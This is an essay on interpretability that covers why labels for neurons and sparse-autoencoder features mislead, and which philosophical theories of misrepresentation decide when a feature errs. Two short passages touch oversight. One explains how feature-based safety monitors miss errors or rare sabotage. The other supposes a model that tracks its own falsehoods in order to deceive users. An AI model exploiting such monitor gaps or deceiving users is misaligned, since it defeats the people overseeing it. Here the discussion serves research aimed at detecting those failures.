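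Neuron 221 seemed to have an obvious meaning in each of three sources of text, but the meaning differed between them. On Quora, its strongest triggers were all questions about the meaning of a song. On Wikipedia, they were sentences that began with a date and described an event. In novels, they were descriptions of characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying whether they were top examples or a random selection. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the top-example sets for 25 neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the patterns changed with the corpus, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for 33 random directions in activation space. A clear theme in the top ten examples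 is therefore weak evidence that a direction means anything.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. The corpora occupy different regions of activation space, so the top sentences along a given direction come from a different region in each corpus. Within a region, neighbouring sentences tend to be about similar things, so the top ten for any direction usually share something. And people sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

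The study found that some directions track the same words in all four corpora. The researchers divided each neuron's activations into five bands and checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from one band to the next. This happened for between 23% and 30% of neuron–word pairs in any single corpus but for 1.9% in all four, so most of the trends held only in some corpora. Chance alone would produce 1.7% in one corpus and almost none in all four.

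The obvious remedy is a more varied corpus. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took its examples from the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and checked that each neuron's top examples came from at least two of them. It also studied neurons that promote one particular next word, which are probably more consistent than most. Even so, the paper acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text.

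Some researchers still label features from narrow corpora. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) labelled 99% of the 131,072 features in one SAE with the five tokens that activated each most strongly, a method it calls standard when no language model writes the labels. All the text came from a mathematics dataset. This is reasonable for studying how the model does mathematics, but a feature that mainly responds to legal contracts would also be labelled with tokens from the mathematics text.

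A corpus may also lack a feature's strongest possible trigger. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses a model that takes a direction and writes texts intended to activate it. For 31% of 512 SAE features, the best of eight such texts activated the feature more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten million tokens. For 11%, none of the eight activated the feature, so generated texts can't yet replace a corpus.

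Even within one corpus, the top examples may vary little. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) found that they were often nearly identical, which led the explainer to describe their shared wording instead of a broader concept. The paper's pipeline gives the explainer the five strongest passages and five others.

### Different meanings at different strengths

Within a single corpus, a unit may respond to one thing strongly and to another weakly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found a clear case in ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. Neuron 136 in its last group of layers responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Neuron 140 responded to birds across its whole activation range, but to different kinds of bird at different strengths.

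Oikarinen and Weng then measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from its top images. They set each neuron to zero and recorded its impact $I(x)$ on each image *x*, which combines the change in the network's accuracy with the change in its loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are). With the images sorted from the strongest activation to the weakest, the share of impact due to the top fraction $\beta$ of the set *D* is

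$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta |D|} |I(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{x \in D} |I(x)|}$$

The top 15 images, the only ones that one popular labelling method uses, accounted for 0.26% of the impact on average. The top tenth accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

Both sides of the argument over weak activations can use these figures. Those 15 images are 0.03% of the total, and each has almost nine times the impact of an average image. But there are so few of them that a label based on them leaves out nearly everything the neuron does. The measure probably favours weak activations somewhat because it adds up absolute values, so small accidental changes never cancel out. The percentages also can't be applied to SAE features, which are inactive on most inputs.

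Language models show a similar pattern. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, recorded neurons in four models while the models read texts sorted by topic or sentiment. For each category, a neuron's activations formed a roughly bell-shaped curve. In the neurons most strongly associated with a category, the curves for different categories overlapped only a little. The researchers therefore assign a concept to a range of activations instead of a whole neuron:

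$$[\mu - \tau\sigma,\; \mu + \tau\sigma]$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activation on texts about the concept, and $\tau$ sets the width of the range. When they tried to erase a concept by suppressing neurons only within its range, they did less damage to other concepts than when they suppressed the neurons entirely. The difference was up to 25 percentage points, and up to 14 in Llama 3.2 3B.

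One example shows that the strongest triggers are not always the clearest. Neuron 1525 in the Llama model is mostly associated with science and technology news. Texts near the middle of its activation range were about microchips. Texts near the upper edge mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet, and those near the lower edge shifted towards sport and world news. But topics overlapped more in less strongly associated neurons and in early layers, and for some neurons the topics' curves coincided completely.

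SAEs are meant to separate such mixtures, but they do so only partly. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a feature's strongest triggers commonly have a clear focus, while weaker ones are noisier. One feature's strongest triggers were about nuclear weapons, and its weaker ones were about international conflict in general. Another responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle, but also weakly to "shuttle" in a text unrelated to space and to "enterprise" in the name of an aircraft carrier. (One of the space shuttles was called *Enterprise*.) The next section discusses whether the network is making a mistake in such cases.

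### Specificity and sensitivity

Exceptions to a label come in two forms. A feature can be active when the concept is absent, or inactive when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues call a feature *specific* if the concept is reliably present whenever the feature is active. A feature is *sensitive* if it is reliably active whenever the concept is present:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept} \mid \text{active}), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(\text{active} \mid \text{concept})$$

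Specificity here is the label's recall from earlier, and sensitivity is its precision. (Medical statisticians define specificity differently, and call the quantity used here the positive predictive value.) Reading a feature's triggers can't reveal poor sensitivity, because the inputs that would show it don't activate the feature.

A researcher could test sensitivity by writing new texts that fit the label and checking whether they activate the feature. If they don't, the problem may be the label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as instructions for web development. Texts written to fit that label never activated the feature, but texts written to fit a narrower label, about the programming language Dart, activated it strongly.

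Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this problem by not using labels:

1. They collected 15 short passages that activate a feature, including its ten strongest triggers.
2. They had GPT-4.1 mini write ten new texts with the same properties.
3. They took the share of the new texts that activated the feature as its sensitivity.

Researchers tested 2,061 of the roughly one million features in an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most did well. But of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 in automated tests, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. So a good label score doesn't guarantee that a feature responds to everything its label describes.

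The new texts might have been poor imitations, so the researchers asked people to compare 62 of the failures with the original triggers, mixed in with other texts as controls. The judges rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for real triggers among the controls, so most of the failures were due to the features rather than poor imitation.

Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. The decline appeared in all seven SAE designs tested. These averages may be too high because the researchers excluded features that were active fewer than 15 times in two million tokens, and features that often stopped responding when a passage was shortened. These rules removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs. The test also did not account for how strongly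 a feature was active.

### Feature absorption

One cause of poor sensitivity is well understood. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature of Gemma 2 2B that is active on words beginning with S and seems to detect them well. But it is inactive on "short", even though the model can spell the word correctly. A second feature, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead.

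This happens because SAE training rewards sparsity. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" by a direction $\mathbf{p}$ and "short" by a direction $\mathbf{c}$, both of length one and perpendicular to each other. At the word "short", the activation vector is $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$. An SAE with one unit for each direction has both units active at strength 1, and pays a sparsity penalty of

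$$\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$$

But the SAE can also give the "short" unit the combined direction $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ and leave the "starts with S" unit inactive. The copy is still perfect, and the penalty falls to

$$\lambda\,\|\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}\| = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$$

The "short" unit has absorbed the general feature. Training favors this result whenever one concept implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known directions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the SAE's unit for the more general direction became inactive exactly when both were present.

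The researchers then checked that the real model uses the absorbed information. The "short" feature's decoder direction is only slightly aligned with a probe for "starts with S", with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature is about five times as active on the word "short" as the main feature is on other words, so it contributes about as much of the S direction. Removing it sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S. When the researchers first subtracted the part aligned with the probe, removing the rest had no significant effect.

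To measure absorption across SAEs, Chanin and colleagues looked for words where a probe correctly detected the first letter, all the main features for that letter were inactive, and one other feature aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect on the answer. The rate is

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. The measure probably underestimates absorption, since it misses cases where several features share the absorbed direction or where the main feature is only weakened. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, extends the measure to cover both cases.

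First letters are a convenient test because everyone agrees on the right answer, but the same thing can happen to more important concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a feature for numbers could stop responding to dates and percentages once these have their own features. A feature for deception might likewise be inactive on one kind of deception.

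Newer designs reduce the problem but don't remove it. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested groups of units, each of which must reconstruct the activations on its own, so the smallest group has to keep the general concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) finds that this reduces "hard" absorption, where the general feature is inactive, but leaves a "soft" form, where the general feature weakens as the specific one strengthens. *C²R* (2026) argues that absorption concerns when units are active, so an earlier fix that only kept decoder directions apart acted on it indirectly. It instead adds a training penalty for redundant activations. In Tian and colleagues' tests, Matryoshka SAEs also became less sensitive as they grew.

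Soft absorption can also make a feature activate weakly on an input that clearly fits its concept. For example, a feature for numbers could activate weakly on "50%" because a feature for percentages activates strongly there. A weak activation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is barely present or that the model is unsure.

### Mixing concepts at the wrong sparsity

Some odd triggers may result from a setting that researchers must choose when they train an SAE, the average number of units active per token (L0). They often treat this choice as a matter of taste, trading sparsity against accuracy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that there is a right value, and that a wrong one makes the SAE mix concepts that tend to occur together.

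Researchers built artificial activations from five known directions, with an average of two present in each activation. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away. One direction tended to occur with each of the other four, and the units for those four each picked up a component of it. When they made that direction tend not to occur with the others, the units picked up a negative component instead. They warn that a feature for French poetry could contain a meaningless negative component for Harry Potter in this way.

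The reconstruction score does not expose the error, and a researcher who relies on it can choose the wrong SAE. In a larger test with 50 directions, about 11 present at a time, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had an average squared error of 2.73. An SAE with all the correct directions, also restricted to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88.

Real models have no known directions to check against, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used indirect evidence. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, SAE features worked best as simple classifiers at an L0 of about 200, and a measure of mixing suggested a similar L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. If those SAEs are too sparse, some of their features' odd triggers come from the SAE and are weak evidence about the model.

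L0 also affects the balance between the two kinds of exception. In the first-letter tests, features in sparser SAEs tended to be rarely active on the wrong words but to miss many of the right ones, while features in less sparse SAEs tended to miss fewer of the right words but to be active on more of the wrong ones. A feature's exceptions therefore depend partly on how the SAE was trained, and another SAE for the same model may have different ones.

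### The argument over weak activations

The main argument for relying on strong activations is that they have larger effects. A feature adds its direction to the reconstruction in proportion to how strongly it activates, and Oikarinen and Weng's top images had far more impact than average ones. A commenter on Aizi's post agrees that top examples are a poor guide, but says that removing small activations harms a language model's predictions less than removing large ones.

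Weak activations are also more likely to come from the SAE than from the network. In June 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team described a blind comparison of SAE designs on the Transformer Circuits Thread. The team hid the weakest activations from the judges because two designs had such distinctive patterns there that the judges could have told which was which. If weak activations depend on the SAE's design, at least some of them don't reflect the model. One commenter on Aizi's post therefore proposed treating a feature as inactive below about half its maximum activation.

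But the network applies no such cut-off, and a weak activation can matter in combination with others. Suppose a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 3)$, where *a* and *b* are the strengths of two features. If *b* is 1, an activation of $a = 0.5$ has no effect, since the sum is below 3. If *b* is 3, the same activation raises the neuron's output from 0 to 0.5. The average effect of *a* over many texts might look negligible, although it matters whenever *b* is high. To show that weak activations can be ignored, researchers would have to remove them in the contexts they care about.

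The most practical reason to care about exceptions is safety. Aizi considers a monitor that shuts down an AI system when a "code error" feature is too active. The feature is also weakly active on many things that are not errors, so a low threshold would cause constant false alarms, while a high one would miss some real errors. Absorption also makes the feature completely inactive on some errors, so no threshold can catch them. The inputs that are most important to catch may also be rare, and a feature for an unusual kind of sabotage might never reach the 15 activations that Tian and colleagues required.

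How much atypical inputs matter depends on what the label is for. Someone who wants to steer a model can reasonably rely on the inputs that activate the feature most strongly, since steering pushes the feature to high values. Someone who wants to know what a feature usually responds to needs a sample drawn from all its activations. Someone using the feature for safety monitoring needs that sample and also tests on texts that should activate the feature, including rare ones that researchers write for the purpose.

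### Reporting the exceptions

Most labels are a single phrase, which leaves the reader to guess which activations it covers. A more informative label would also include:

- the corpus it comes from, and whether the pattern holds in others;
- the range of strengths in which it holds, and the share of activations in that range;
- what the feature responds to outside that range;
- any inputs that fit the label but leave the feature inactive, and which feature is active instead.

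Much of this is easy to collect. Aizi suggests that Anthropic's public feature pages should give the share of activations in each interval of strength, which software could count automatically. Aizi also suggests searching a corpus for the exact words "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting how active the feature is on each occurrence, which would quickly show any occurrences where it is inactive.

The entry for the invented feature with three labels might read: "Activations above strength 6 are on violins (5% of activations), those from 1 to 6 are on other instruments (25%), and those below 1 are on words about evenings out (70%). The feature is inactive on 'Stradivarius', which has its own feature. This description is based on newspaper text only."

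## When is an atypical trigger the network's mistake?

A complete list of a feature's exceptions doesn't show which of them are mistakes. Suppose a network names the animal in a photograph. Its training photographs were all well lit and correctly labelled, and during training one feature was active only on horses. Later, somebody shows the network a photograph of a cow at night. The feature becomes active and the network answers "horse". If the feature means "horse", the network has made a mistake. But perhaps the feature means "horse or cow at night", in which case its activation on the cow was correct. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because "horse or cow at night" is a disjunction (a list of alternatives joined by "or").

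### Why correlation can't decide

The problem arises for what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, which says that an internal state represents whatever reliably causes it. In *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins notes two immediate difficulties for this theory. Some things that aren't cats cause the state that is supposed to mean "cat", and some cats don't cause it. These are the failures of specificity and sensitivity that researchers find in features.

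Suppose that, after training, 1,000 photographs activate the horse feature, of which 950 show horses and 50 show cows at night. The label "horse" fits 95% of them, while "horse or cow at night" fits all of them. Anyone who chooses labels by how well they fit the triggers will prefer the second. Any other exception can be added to the label in the same way, so by this standard no trigger could be a mistake.

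Comparing networks doesn't help either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses the claim that large models converge on the same representations because they all approximate the same reality. The evidence is that different models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. But two networks could match perfectly in this way and both respond to cows at night, and we still couldn't tell whether that response is part of what their representations mean or a mistake they both make.

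The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports Fodor's objection to counting only what activates a feature in good light, where only horses do. Even if a state means "horse" in good light, we still have to explain why it doesn't mean "horse or cow" in bad light. Good light seems the right standard only because we already assume the state is for detecting horses.

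### A mistaken feature can look polysemantic

In the forum dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, John and Steve argue that interpretability researchers have inherited this problem without noticing. Researchers often look for a direction that is active if and only if horses are involved. If a network has a direction for horses but sometimes makes mistakes about them, that direction will fail the test. Even if researchers find it, they may call it polysemantic because it also responds to some cows.

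We can separate some of these cases by making the image clearer. If the feature becomes inactive when we brighten the photograph of the cow, its response depended on poor evidence, as we would expect of a mistake. This result rules out the label "horse or cow", but not "horse or *cow at night*", which also predicts that the feature will be inactive on a well-lit cow. The vision neuron that responds to both snow and dogs, however, should still respond to a dog in a better photograph.

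One reader of the dialogue points out that the SAE could also cause an odd trigger. So before asking whether the network made a mistake, researchers should use ablation to check that the feature's response to the cow affects the answer.

### Dretske: what the feature learned to indicate

Fred Dretske's solution adds a history to the correlation. In his *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if

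$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

where *k* is what the receiver already knows. Information in this sense can't be false. In the example, an active feature makes a horse only 95% likely, so it doesn't carry the information that a horse is present. It does carry the information that there is a horse or a cow at night.

To explain how a state can be wrong, Dretske looks at what happened while the system was learning. A state's content is the information it developed to carry during that period, and a belief is false when the state later occurs without carrying that information. In Dretske's later work, the state gets this role through conditioning. As the philosopher Stephen Stich summarises it, a state comes to cause a movement because it indicates something, and indicating that thing becomes its function.

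Similarly, when the feature is active on a photograph labelled "horse", training strengthens its connection to the answer "horse". Since only horses activated the feature during training, its function is to indicate horses, and the response to the cow is an error. To check this in a real network, a researcher would need the training data and saved copies of the network from different stages of training. If the feature was active on even one cow during training, it never carried the information that a horse was present, unless the researcher can treat that case as outside the normal background conditions.

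Fodor objected that nobody can say when a creature has finished learning. This is less of a problem for networks, because developers know when they stopped changing the weights, although many models go through several stages of training. His other objection is harder to answer. The feature would also have been active on a cow at night if one had appeared just before training ended, so we need a reason to say that the network learned "horse" rather than "horse or cow at night".

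One could reply that the photograph's label would have been "cow", so training would have weakened the response. That seems right up to a point, but people wrote the labels, so the reply explains what the network's features mean partly by what those people meant, which Dretske wanted to avoid.

Dretske himself also raised a problem, about bacteria that are poisoned by oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud without oxygen. A nearby bar magnet can lead them up into oxygen, which kills them. One could say that the bacteria's magnets misrepresented where the safe mud was, or that they correctly indicated the local magnetic field. Similarly, a horse feature indicates horses only by indicating a pattern of pixels, so it might represent the pattern instead. Dretske's remedy was to require that a creature be able to keep learning new ways to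 detect the same thing, which a network with fixed weights can't do.

### Fodor: which response depends on which?

Fodor's own solution does without a history. On his theory of *asymmetric dependence*, a state means "horse" if three conditions hold:

- it is a law that horses cause the state;
- anything else that causes it does so only because horses do, and not the other way round;
- this dependence holds at the present moment, and is not just a fact about how the responses arose.

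When a feature that responds to horses also activates on a cow at night, the activation counts as an error if it happens only because the cow looks like a horse. The feature wouldn't respond to the cow if it didn't respond to horses, but it could still respond to horses without responding to the cow.

In a network, researchers could try to test this by editing the weights. Take a toy feature with activation

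$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - c)$$

where *b* is 1 if the photograph shows a large four-legged body, and *c* is 1 if horns are visible. A horse gives 1. A cow by day gives 1 − 1 = 0. At night the horns are hidden, so the cow gives 1. If we delete *b*, the feature stops responding to horses and also to cows at night. If we instead subtract a signal for udders that is detectable in the dark, only the response to the cow disappears. This is the pattern that Fodor's theory requires.

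But we could also subtract a signal for manes. The feature then stops responding to horses but still responds to the cow at night, which suggests that its response to the cow never depended on its response to horses. The result depends on the edit, and our reason for preferring one edit can't assume that the feature means "horse".

A well-known objection from Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa also applies to interpretability. A microelectrode could cause almost any brain state, whether or not horses also caused it. Similarly, steering can activate a network's horse feature without a horse, and would still do so if horses had no effect on the feature. If steering counts as a cause, hardly any feature meets Fodor's second condition.

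### Millikan and Neander: what was the response selected for?

Teleosemantic theories explain a state's content by its function, in the sense in which the heart's function is to pump blood. On the usual account, a thing's function depends on its history. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive, while the thumping noise they made did not. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping blood, and a state with the function of representing horses can likewise go wrong and still represent horses.

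Ruth Millikan focuses on the *consumer*, the process that uses a representation. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau illustrates the idea with vervet monkeys, which climb trees when they hear the call for leopards and look up when they hear the call for eagles. Each call is true when the listeners' response to it would help them survive. Generally, a state represents the condition that explains why the consumer succeeded on the past occasions that led to its being selected.

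The standard example is a frog that flicks out its tongue at any small, dark, moving thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Millikan's theory implies that the frog's visual state means "frog food here", because flicking the tongue helped the frog's ancestors only when it got them food. On this theory, a frog that snaps at an inedible pellet has made a mistake.

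The condition doesn't have to hold most of the time. A beaver's tail slap can mean "danger" even if most slaps are false alarms, provided that the true alarms explain why other beavers still respond. A feature's most frequent triggers could therefore be errors, which is a reason not to determine its meaning by counting triggers. A state could even misrepresent every time under certain conditions. *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (Mendelovici 2012) argues that theories like Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's have difficulty allowing for this when the error is general, as it would be if nothing were really coloured. *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics* (2014) replies that teleosemantics can accommodate most such cases.

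A feature's consumers are the later parts of the network that use it. A researcher would have to find them, identify the training examples on which using the feature improved the network's answers, and explain the improvement. In our example, answering "horse" was correct only when there was a horse, so responding to the cow is an error. But a feature can have several consumers. If the network also had to classify photographs as indoor or outdoor, and used the same feature to do it, responding to a cow at night would help with that task just as much as responding to a horse.

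Critics object that Millikan's theory can assign contents too far removed from what the system detects. Paul Pietroski imagines the kimu, animals with a mutation that makes them enjoy seeing red. Each morning they climb a hill to look at red things, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. On Millikan's theory, their visual state means that there are no predators here, although they might not recognise a predator if they saw one. Millikan accepts this result.

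The objection matters for interpretability. Suppose one photographer took most of the horse pictures, and the feature responds to that photographer's watermark. The network's answers were correct because the pictures showed horses, so Millikan's theory seems to support the label "horse". A researcher would want the label to mention the watermark, because that would reveal the network's shortcut.

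On Karen Neander's theory, a sensory state represents what the system was selected to respond to, and a system can only be selected to respond to something that affects it. Nutritional value has no effect on a frog's eye, so the frog's state means "small, dark, moving thing", and responding to the pellet is not a mistake. Our toy feature represents a large four-legged body without visible horns, so its activation on the cow at night is not a mistake either. To apply the theory, a researcher would vary one property of the photograph at a time, find which ones change the activation, and then check which of these responses training had favoured.

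Critics doubt that Neander's theory leaves enough room for error. A state can still misfire, as when a brain-damaged frog snaps at its own limbs. But under the theory, many apparent mistakes count as correct reports of how things look. The "coffee" feature that was also active on "coffin", for example, would be correctly detecting the letters "coff". Neander also intended the theory for sensory states, and it is unclear how many network features resemble these. For animal signals, Withrington combines the two approaches by requiring that what a signal represents benefit the receiver and be among the signal's causes.

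### Shea: what task was the network trained to do?

Nicholas Shea's theory fits artificial networks more easily, because it doesn't require natural selection or a clear division between producers and consumers. Shea starts with a system's *task functions*, which are outcomes that the system can produce from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. These outcomes must also have been stabilised by selection, by learning or by contributing to the system's survival, unless the system was deliberately designed to produce them. A state's content comes from the relation to the world that explains how the state helps to produce those outcomes.

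For the animal-naming network, the stabilised outcome is a correct name. The feature helped to produce correct names because it was correlated with horses. Cows at night never contributed to that success, so the feature's response to one is an error. To establish this, a researcher would have to check that the network names horses correctly in varied photographs, find the feedback that made it do so, and show that the feature's correlation with horses explains its contribution to correct naming.

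Shea's account may assign contents that are too specific, a worry critics first raised against Millikan's. A frog's ancestors benefited only from food that wasn't infected, but surely the frog's state doesn't mean "uninfected food". Our network's training photographs were all well lit, so its past successes all involved horses in good light. If the feature means "horse in good light", the network is also mistaken when it recognises a horse at night.

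Another reader of the forum dialogue points out that if none of a person's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, selection never acted against a brain region's response to one. The reader suggests asking instead whether future selection would remove the response. Researchers can test this in a network by training it further on photographs taken at night. But the result will depend on how they label those photographs, so they also have to explain why those labels are the right standard.

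### Swampman

The best-known objection to historical theories is a thought experiment that Donald Davidson published in 1987. By chance, a collision of particles in a swamp produces an exact physical copy of Davidson, called Swampman. Swampman talks and acts as Davidson would, but nothing selected or trained any part of him. On the standard teleosemantic theories, his brain states have no content, so he believes nothing and can't be wrong about anything. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, calls this "the scariest threat by far" to such theories.

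A computer generating random numbers could, by chance, produce exactly the weights of our trained network. Every activation, ablation and steering experiment would then give the same results on both networks. But on a historical theory, only the trained one is mistaken about the cow. A researcher who has the weights but not the training record therefore can't tell whether either network has made a mistake.

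Defenders of historical theories have several replies. Millikan and Neander argue that our intuition about Swampman is wrong, just as somebody in 1700 might have wrongly thought there could be water without H₂O. Papineau argues that teleosemantics describes what representation is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Shea holds that Swampman begins without settled contents but can acquire them as he learns from feedback. Landau and Keren see this as a useful model for AI systems.

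Other philosophers define function without appeal to history. Bence Nanay holds that a part's function is whatever *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. Hundertmark thinks such theories face a dilemma. If a part's function depends on its actual circumstances, then a creature's states lose their content when its circumstances are bad enough. If the function depends on how the part would behave under standard conditions, something has to determine which conditions are standard, and the most plausible candidate is the history of selection or design.

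### Do mistakes show up as wrong predictions?

A reader who replied to the forum dialogue rejects appeals to purpose altogether, and proposes that responding to a cow at night is a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight would reveal. If someone expects brown fur or black-and-white spots with equal probability, their state may well mean "horse or cow at night", but someone who confidently expects a horse and then sees a cow was wrong. This standard doesn't depend on history, so it also applies to Swampman.

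A network's predictions can also help researchers tell whether an atypical trigger is a mistake. Suppose a network predicts the next frame of a video, and half the dark scenes that activate its horse feature show cows. In each scene, someone is about to switch on a light. If the network assigns a 50% probability to the next frame showing a horse, "horse or cow at night" describes the feature well. If it assigns 95%, the network has probably mistaken some cows for horses. Researchers could then ablate the feature to test whether the prediction depends on it.

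Predictions can go wrong for other reasons, though. A network might correctly identify a horse but wrongly predict that its coat is brown. The proposal also assumes that we know what the prediction is about. This is easiest to know at the network's output, where training compares the prediction with the actual next frame or token. An intermediate layer's prediction is another internal state that researchers have to interpret.

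A feature's error may also not be the network's error, because later layers can correct it. Other readers of the dialogue stress that training selects whole networks, and not always their parts. Suppose one feature is active on horses and cows at night, and another on horses and submarines. The network can recognise a horse by checking that both are active, so it never mistakes a cow for a horse, and neither feature needs to have the function of detecting only horses.

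### Training or deployment?

The dialogue ends by suggesting that researchers look at what training optimised a feature to do. Steve raises an odd consequence of this for language models. If a model trained to predict text says that the earth is flat because the text is likely to continue that way, it has done what it was trained to do. People call the statement false because they apply a different standard.

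*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 paper, argues that this other standard is the right one. It proposes that a system has a *deployment function* to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even though it was trained to predict text. A component gets its function from what it contributes to the system. If the horse feature helps a network count horses by carrying information about them, then carrying that information is its function, and the feature misrepresents when it fails to do so.

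The paper uses Roman concrete to answer the objection that engineers can't give a purpose to features they know nothing about. Roman concrete resists seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that stop cracks from spreading. The Romans didn't know about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so on this view the minerals' function was to form the plates.

Daniel Dennett had used a similar example in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988). A vending machine built to accept American quarters enters a certain state when somebody inserts one, and sometimes when somebody inserts a worthless metal disc. Entering that state in response to a disc is an error. If a company moves the machine to Panama and uses it to accept quarter-balboas, which have the same size and weight, the mechanism is unchanged, but entering the state in response to an American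 quarter is now an error. Dennett thinks the same holds for people, and there is no deeper fact about what their states mean. Many philosophers, including Fodor and Dretske, disagree.

The network's response to a cow can be an error by the standard of training but not by that of deployment, or the reverse. Suppose a highway agency uses our network's horse feature to warn drivers about large animals on the road. The agency wants the feature to respond to a cow at night, although that response was an error by the standard of training. Suppose instead that the people who labelled the training photographs had mistaken cows at night for horses. Training would then have favoured the response, but it would still be an error for a farmer who uses the network to count horses.

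The table applies each view to the original example, in which training used only well-lit, correctly labelled photographs.

| View | What the feature represents | Is the cow at night a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation alone | horse or cow at night | no |
| Dretske | what it learned to indicate: horses | yes |
| Fodor | the cause on which its other causes depend | yes, if that cause is horses |
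| Millikan | what explains its consumers' past success: horses | yes |
| Neander | the visible properties it was selected to respond to | no |
| Shea | what explains success at the trained task: horses | yes |
| Wrong predictions | what the network goes on to expect | yes, if it confidently expects a horse |
| Deployment functions | what helps with the present use | yes for counting horses, no for warning drivers |

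Deployment functions fit the reasons people study networks. Somebody who wants to know why a medical chatbot gives bad advice is asking about its present job, and may have no access to its training. But if function depends on deployment, a feature's meaning changes whenever the network's job does. A general-purpose model has millions of users with different aims, so one feature could represent many things at once. The proposal may also face a version of Hundertmark's dilemma. If a farmer uses the network only at night, and the feature never helps to count horses then, it is hard to say that the feature has the function of helping without referring to conditions in which it would help.

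Deployment functions also place the standard of error outside the network, which is not enough for some purposes. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) concerns a richer kind of representation, in which a mismatch must count as a failure within the system's own organisation and not only in an observer's judgement. The difference matters most when a model may be working against the people who deploy it. A model might use one feature to track which of its statements are false, so that it can deceive its users more consistently. The feature contributes nothing to the job they gave the model, so it has no deployment function and, on this proposal, no content. Researchers looking for deception would have to interpret that feature by what the model uses it for.

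## Does a feature's content depend on the world outside the network?

If a feature gets its function from training or from use, nobody can work out what it represents from the weights alone. This is a form of *externalism*, the view that the content of an internal state depends partly on the system's surroundings or history. Philosophers developed externalism to explain how people's words and thoughts refer to things, and their arguments apply even to a feature with a label as simple as "water".

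### Twin Earth and the history of names

In 1975, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different substance that looks and behaves like H₂O. You have a twin there whose brain works exactly as yours does. When you say "water" you refer to H₂O, while your twin refers to XYZ. Chalmers explains that your beliefs differ too, since you believe that there is water in the ocean and your twin doesn't. Because your brains work the same way, these differences must come from the world around you.

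Saul Kripke argued for a similar conclusion about names. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it spreads from one speaker to the next. Someone at the far end of this chain may know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist. They still refer to Feynman when they use the name, even if most of their beliefs about him are false, because the chain leads back to him. Kripke added that each speaker must intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they learned it from, so someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark starts a new chain.

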